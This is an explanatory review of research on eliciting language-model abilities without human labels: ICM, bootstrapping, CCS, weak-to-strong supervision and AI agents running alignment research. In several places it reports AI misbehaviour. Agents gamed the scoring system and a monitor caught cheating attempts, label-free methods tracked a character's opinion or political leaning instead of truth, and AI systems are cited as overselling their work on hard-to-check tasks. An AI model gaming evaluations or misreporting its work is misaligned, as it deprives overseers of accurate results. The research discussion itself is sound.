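A prompt with a few randomly labeled examples, half marked True and half False regardless of the truth, recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap between a base model's unaided score and its best score. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example brought accuracy to within a point of what golden examples achieved. Random labels don't show the model which answers are right, but the examples do show it the task and the form of the answer, so much of the gap comes from the model not understanding the question. Golden labels still helped on GSM8K, where random examples levelled off at about 61% and golden ones reached about 68%.

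Bootstrapping closed most of what remained of the gap. The researchers took the model's unaided predictions on some of the training data, put eight of them into a prompt as examples, used that prompt to label more data, then repeated the step with a longer prompt. After each round they could also enforce consistency by marking the answer the model rated highest as True and any answers contradicting it as False. With prompting alone, bootstrapping and consistency together recovered 83% to 100% of the gap, and with fine-tuning they recovered 91% to 99%. Further rounds added a point or two at most. Keeping only confident predictions helped on TruthfulQA in the first round but made little difference after that.

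Even without bootstrapping, fine-tuning on the model's unaided predictions almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels for GSM8K and Alpaca, once the researchers had made those predictions consistent. This did not work on TruthfulQA.

The explicit search for mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues had considered the most important part of ICM, therefore seems unnecessary on these datasets. A researcher who supervised the follow-up commented on Wen and colleagues' forum post that they were now "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who had been replicating ICM separately, agreed that consistency and the prompt's name for the concept, such as "truthfulness" or "helpfulness", mattered much more.

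Mutual predictability still plays some part in bootstrapping. The method chooses each new label in light of earlier ones, which tends to make the labels predict each other even though nothing in the method measures this. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of the connection. It defines the coherence of a set of labels as the sum of the log probabilities of each label given those before it, whereas ICM conditions each label on all the others. The paper proves that simple bootstrapping approximately samples sets of labels in proportion to their joint probability, although the approximation gets worse when one pushes the method towards only the most probable sets. On this account, ICM and bootstrapping have closely related objectives, but bootstrapping needs much less computing. ICM's large-scale variant, which relabels in rounds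 and relies on the most confident prediction, already looks a lot like bootstrapping with consistency.

Bootstrapping is much faster than ICM. Each step of ICM recomputes the probability of every label assigned so far, so doubling the dataset roughly quadruples the work. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four Nvidia H200 chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples from the same dataset in about 40 minutes. For this reason, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) later used bootstrapping instead of ICM.

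The follow-up also found that the consistency rule in the original TruthfulQA experiment relied on the answer key. The rule required the model to give the same label to all answers that shared a golden label. For example, the key lists London, Rome and Moscow among the wrong answers to a question about Europe's biggest city that does not host a national government. The model had to mark these all True or all False, so recognising one obvious error determined the labels of the others. The TruthfulQA score is therefore not entirely label-free, though the leak probably explains only part of it, since removing the consistency term moderately hurt performance on that dataset. Wen and colleagues' blog summary describes a rule that would not need the key.

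Prompts in the original code also ended with a stray space. Llama's vocabulary usually attaches the space to the start of the next word, so a prompt that already ends in one leads the model to predict a number. Given "The capital of France is" with a space after it, the model continued with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved unaided accuracy a little and improved accuracy with random examples more. The original experiments may therefore have understated the base models' performance, and perhaps ICM's as well.

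Shrivastava and colleagues could not correct for this by running ICM again, because they failed to reproduce it. With the official code and settings that the original authors confirmed, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On a fourth dataset, about the gender of blog authors, it reached about 65% and fell back to 60%. Stopping at the peak would not be a fair test, since a developer without labels could not tell when accuracy had peaked. Other researchers told them of similar trouble. They therefore compared the simpler methods with the ICM scores in the original paper, which came from slightly different prompts. But ICM has worked for at least one other group. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied it to moral judgements and found that training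 on its labels did as well as training on human labels, or better.

The simple methods fell behind golden labels when there was more data. GSM8K and Alpaca both have more than ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on golden labels gained roughly another 10 points. The label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. They suggest that a large set of golden labels teaches the model something new, which no method of drawing out existing abilities can do. They conclude that matching a couple of thousand golden labels on these datasets "is not a very high bar", because the training sets are roughly balanced between True and False, every question has a definite answer, and no other feature stands out to the model more than the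 one the researchers want.

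## Training without human labels where people judge badly

ICM's results on school maths and common misconceptions save labelling work, but people can already check those answers. Wen's larger claim concerns tasks that people judge badly. Wen and colleagues argue for it in steps:

1. On such tasks, human labels contain errors, and a model trained on them learns to copy or exploit the errors.
2. A base model has already learned concepts such as truth, correctness and helpfulness from its training text.
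3. Labels that fit together according to the model will follow the concept the developer has in mind.
4. Training on those labels can therefore take a model past the limit of human judgement.

The 2024 experiment with human evaluators supports the first step, although its critics dispute how much. The remaining steps need evidence from outside the standard benchmarks.

### A task on which models beat people

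Wen and colleagues wanted a task on which language models already far outperform people, and chose guessing an author's gender. They took pairs of posts from the Blog Authorship Corpus, an academic dataset in which bloggers reported their own details. Each pair had one post by a man and one by a woman, and the task was to pick the man's. Five native English speakers tried 100 of the test pairs and got 60% right. Llama reached 79.7% after fine-tuning on ICM's labels and 80.5% after fine-tuning on golden labels. With only 100 pairs, the human score could be off by about ten points either way, but Llama's lead was about 20 points.

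Human labels would have been a poor guide here, since the annotators also labelled 48 training pairs for use in prompts and were right only 53.8% of the time. But fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels reached 77.0%. So a model given ordinary training on human ratings can still make good use of an ability that people lack. The ICM figure also needs some caution, because this is one of the datasets on which Shrivastava and colleagues failed to reproduce ICM.

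Wen and colleagues could score the test only because the bloggers had stated their gender, so the test cannot show that the method works on questions nobody can answer. Base models may also be less prepared for such questions. The web contains many posts that reveal the writer's gender, so a base model has plenty of correct examples to learn from. On an open research question, the training text mostly contains what people believe, and a model might learn those beliefs better than it learns the truth.

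### When another concept stands out more

Wen and colleagues also built a test that ICM was bound to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. The task description asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because neither the description nor what a base model has learned about good poetry suggests preferring poems that mention the sun. ICM needs the concept to be salient, meaning that the base model already has it and would apply it given only the task description.

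The researchers noticed the failure because they had the answer key. A developer without one could easily have ended up with coherent labels based on some other idea of a good poem.

It is harder to deal with a concept that the model does have but that competes with a more prominent one. Burns and colleagues had designed the older label-free method CCS on the assumption that few features of a language model besides truth satisfy the same consistency properties. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy them. For each question, CCS trains a probe $p$ to make this loss small:

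$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

Here $x^+$ is the question followed by "Yes" and $x^-$ is the same question followed by "No". Let $h$ be 1 if the question contains the word "banana" and 0 otherwise, and take a probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The first term is zero because the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero because one of them is always zero. This probe therefore achieves the best possible loss, just as a perfect truth detector would, even though it only detects the word "banana".

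The proof does not show which probe the training will find, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, they asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, about film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. All the label-free methods they tried fell to 50% accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the resulting classifiers had learned to detect the added word. In a more natural version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the methods learned to predict Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expected future label-free methods to have the same trouble separating a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character in the text.

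Wen and colleagues accept this criticism of CCS and reply that mutual predictability addresses it. Mutual predictability works against arbitrary labels that follow no pattern the model recognises, but it is much weaker against labels that copy Alice's opinion. Once a few labelled examples copy her opinion, a language model can predict the remaining labels very well, so the ICM score could favour her opinion over the truth.

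The stress tests by Canavan and colleagues suggest that this worry is justified. They tested CCS, several other probes, and bootstrapping, which is related to ICM but takes less compute. They didn't test ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model. When they added a character who agreed at random with one of two GSM8K solutions, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when the change was extra punctuation, and less than two when it was a different tense. On LIAR, a set of political statements with fact-checkers' verdicts, they asked which statements were factually correct. Bootstrapping and nearly every other method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy. Bootstrapping did better on news-site comments, where it was the only method that followed an instruction to look for sexual explicitness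 rather than general toxicity.

Canavan and colleagues ran two more tests that lacked other conveniences of the standard benchmarks. A developer looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples, so in the first test they used training sets in which 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe. None of the methods that learned from these sets got above an AUROC of 75% at ranking safe sequences above malicious ones. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 87% with the larger Llama model, but only 67% with the smaller one. In the second test, they mixed maths solutions with political value judgements that have no correct answer. The methods assigned about as much confidence to the political judgements as to the maths solutions.

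Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many label-free predictors and adding labelled data from easier tasks, but neither fixed these problems reliably. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, since developers would use these methods where they have no labels to check against. A commenter on Wen and colleagues' forum announcement described the case that matters most, in which an AI knows that what people want to hear differs from what it believes to be true. LIAR is fairly close to that case, and most of the methods failed on it.

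### Moral judgements

ICM is appealing for labeling moral judgments because people disagree about morality and their labels carry their biases. Alizadeh and colleagues ran the algorithm with four open models. For every model, ICM's labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time on a sample from the Norm Bank, a collection of crowd workers' verdicts on everyday conduct.

ICM's results varied more on ETHICS, which sorts short scenarios by moral framework. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, ICM raised accuracy on commonsense morality from 67% to 96%, but on utilitarian questions only from 49% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak result to the difficulty of weighing consequences. But their example of a utilitarian item asks which of two afternoons with a younger brother was more pleasant, so some of the difficulty may come from the questions themselves.

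These scores measure agreement with people, and ETHICS excludes scenarios on which annotators disagreed. The study therefore shows that base models have learned widely shared moral views, but it does not test contested cases.

A third test used 8,094 statements that members of various groups have, or should have, a particular human right. Models failed on 11.97% of them before further training, chat versions on 9.85%, and ICM's labels on 4.1%. But a model passes by affirming the rights, and ICM tends to drift towards giving everything the same label. Labels that drifted towards True would also score well, so ICM's low failure rate is weaker evidence of reduced bias than it looks.

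### Claude assistants trained without human labels

ICM chooses among a few fixed labels. Qiu and colleagues explain that conditioning each label on all the others takes too much compute for open-ended text. Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by having ICM label which of two responses is better, then using those labels in place of human ratings in RLHF.

Wen and colleagues built the assistant from Claude 3.5 Haiku in the June 2025 version of the paper, then replaced that experiment in the January 2026 revision with one on the larger Claude 4 Sonnet. For the Sonnet experiment, they used the scalable variant of ICM, which fine-tunes the model instead of prompting it. Measuring mutual predictability exactly in this way would require a separate model for each of the 5,000 examples. The variant approximates it by relabelling the data one part at a time. With ten parts, for example, each round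 requires only ten models.

| | June 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's base model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Source of the labels | ICM with Claude 3 Haiku for 6,000 examples, then a first reward model for the rest of nearly 400,000 | Scalable ICM with Claude 4 Sonnet for 5,000 pairs |
| Length of reinforcement learning | 20,000 episodes | 250,000 episodes |
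| Grader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's production reward model | Claude 4 Opus's production reward model |
| Reward model against its human-supervised counterpart | Better (75.0% against 72.2%) | Worse on average |
| Assistant against its human-supervised counterpart | Won 60% of comparisons | Equal on average |

The Sonnet assistant scored higher than its counterpart on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better for maths and code, where answers are clearly right or wrong. The assistant also learned faster, at 2.5 times its counterpart's speed on the chat categories.

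That an assistant trained this way can keep up at all is impressive, but the revised result supports a more modest claim than the original did. On RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, the label-free reward model trained on 5,000 pairs improved from 69% with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 79% with Claude 4 Sonnet. It slightly beat human supervision with Haiku but lost to it with Sonnet. Most reward models were close to chance on two difficult parts of the test, while Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Sonnet must have learned something from those labels that ICM had failed to draw out.

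Wen and colleagues still expect training without human labels to outperform training with them once models are broadly better than people at the task. ICM already has an advantage where human labels are scarce, since its labels for 5,000 pairs gave better results than 512 human labels with both models.

In both versions, another reward model graded the assistants, and the paper reports no ratings from people. Anthropic's production reward models presumably reflect human preferences too. If so, the grades measure how well the assistants meet the existing standard, but they cannot show that the assistants do better where people judge badly.

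### Automated researchers

Ignoring human labels altogether is an extreme choice, because even a poor supervisor provides some information. Weak-to-strong supervision keeps that information by training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways of doing this. They scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

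$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{strong model's score with golden labels} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

PGR is like the measure Shrivastava and colleagues used, except that the gap starts from the weak teacher's score instead of the strong model's unaided score. A PGR of 0 means no improvement on the teacher, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as golden ones.

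The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods, including a simple form of unsupervised elicitation, and got no higher than 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and were free to invent new methods, so the comparison is better evidence of what cheap, large-scale search can do than of research skill.

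One of the agents' best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combined weak labels with coherence. It trained a CCS probe on the strong model and gave more weight to examples where the probe and the weak teacher agreed. Later it rewarded the strong model for giving the same verdict regardless of the order of the two responses. A CCS probe can separate answers into two groups without showing which group is better, so the method used the teacher's labels to determine that.

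The agents also gamed the scoring in ways that none of the authors had predicted, exploiting patterns in the data and feedback from the scoring system. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. But the agents could submit unlimited attempts, so even methods that did not game the scoring may have been overfitted to the test. Results on new tasks are a better guide. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, while the second-best scored 0.75 on maths and worsened performance on code.

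The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post, it had scored 0.78. The production trial is therefore weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues attribute the result to the base model's weak signals on production data, and suspect that their way of eliciting its preferences was too simple.

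In August 2026, Chen and colleagues, including Wen, gave agents the broader job of reducing ten alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train small open models and tried to improve scores on several public benchmarks at once. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and 74% of their methods used text that the target model had generated. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

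The agents' best methods also beat the best of 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures the researchers had submitted ideas for. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The check on side effects was also loose. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, and the methods still passed. A monitor detected cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, and none of those attempts became a reported method.

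In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. Its training used only about 2,400 examples, though the early version had already received some alignment training.

Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, partly because benchmarks are harder to fool than people. This choice makes the results easier to trust, but it also makes them more about the supply of research labour than about the limits of human judgement.

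### What people still have to do

Wen treats those limits as a separate problem. Greenblatt's forum post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI systems that oversell their work on tasks that are hard to check. In the comments, Wen told another reader "you are conflating two distinct problems: elicitation and scalable oversight", and said elicitation methods with little or no supervision could work on superhuman tasks. The reader had not denied this, but wanted to know how practice in other settings would help. Wen replied that methods found on some tasks might carry over to others, and that some superhuman tasks have answers to train on. One of Wen's examples was predicting research results, which Wen had studied in an earlier paper.

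The distinction is fair, since drawing out an ability and checking an answer call for different techniques, but in practice a developer has to deal with both problems when deciding whether elicitation has worked. According to the ICM announcement, the algorithm gives "limited control over the resulting model's behavior", and people still have to supply a task description or a constitution, which is a written set of principles for how an assistant should behave. In the paper, Wen and colleagues propose that people write the principles, ICM labels which responses follow them better, and people then check whether the model has understood the principles as intended. For that check they recommend scalable oversight techniques, citing, among others, the decomposition method from Wen's code-repair study, which Wen had tested only on programs that people knew to be faulty.
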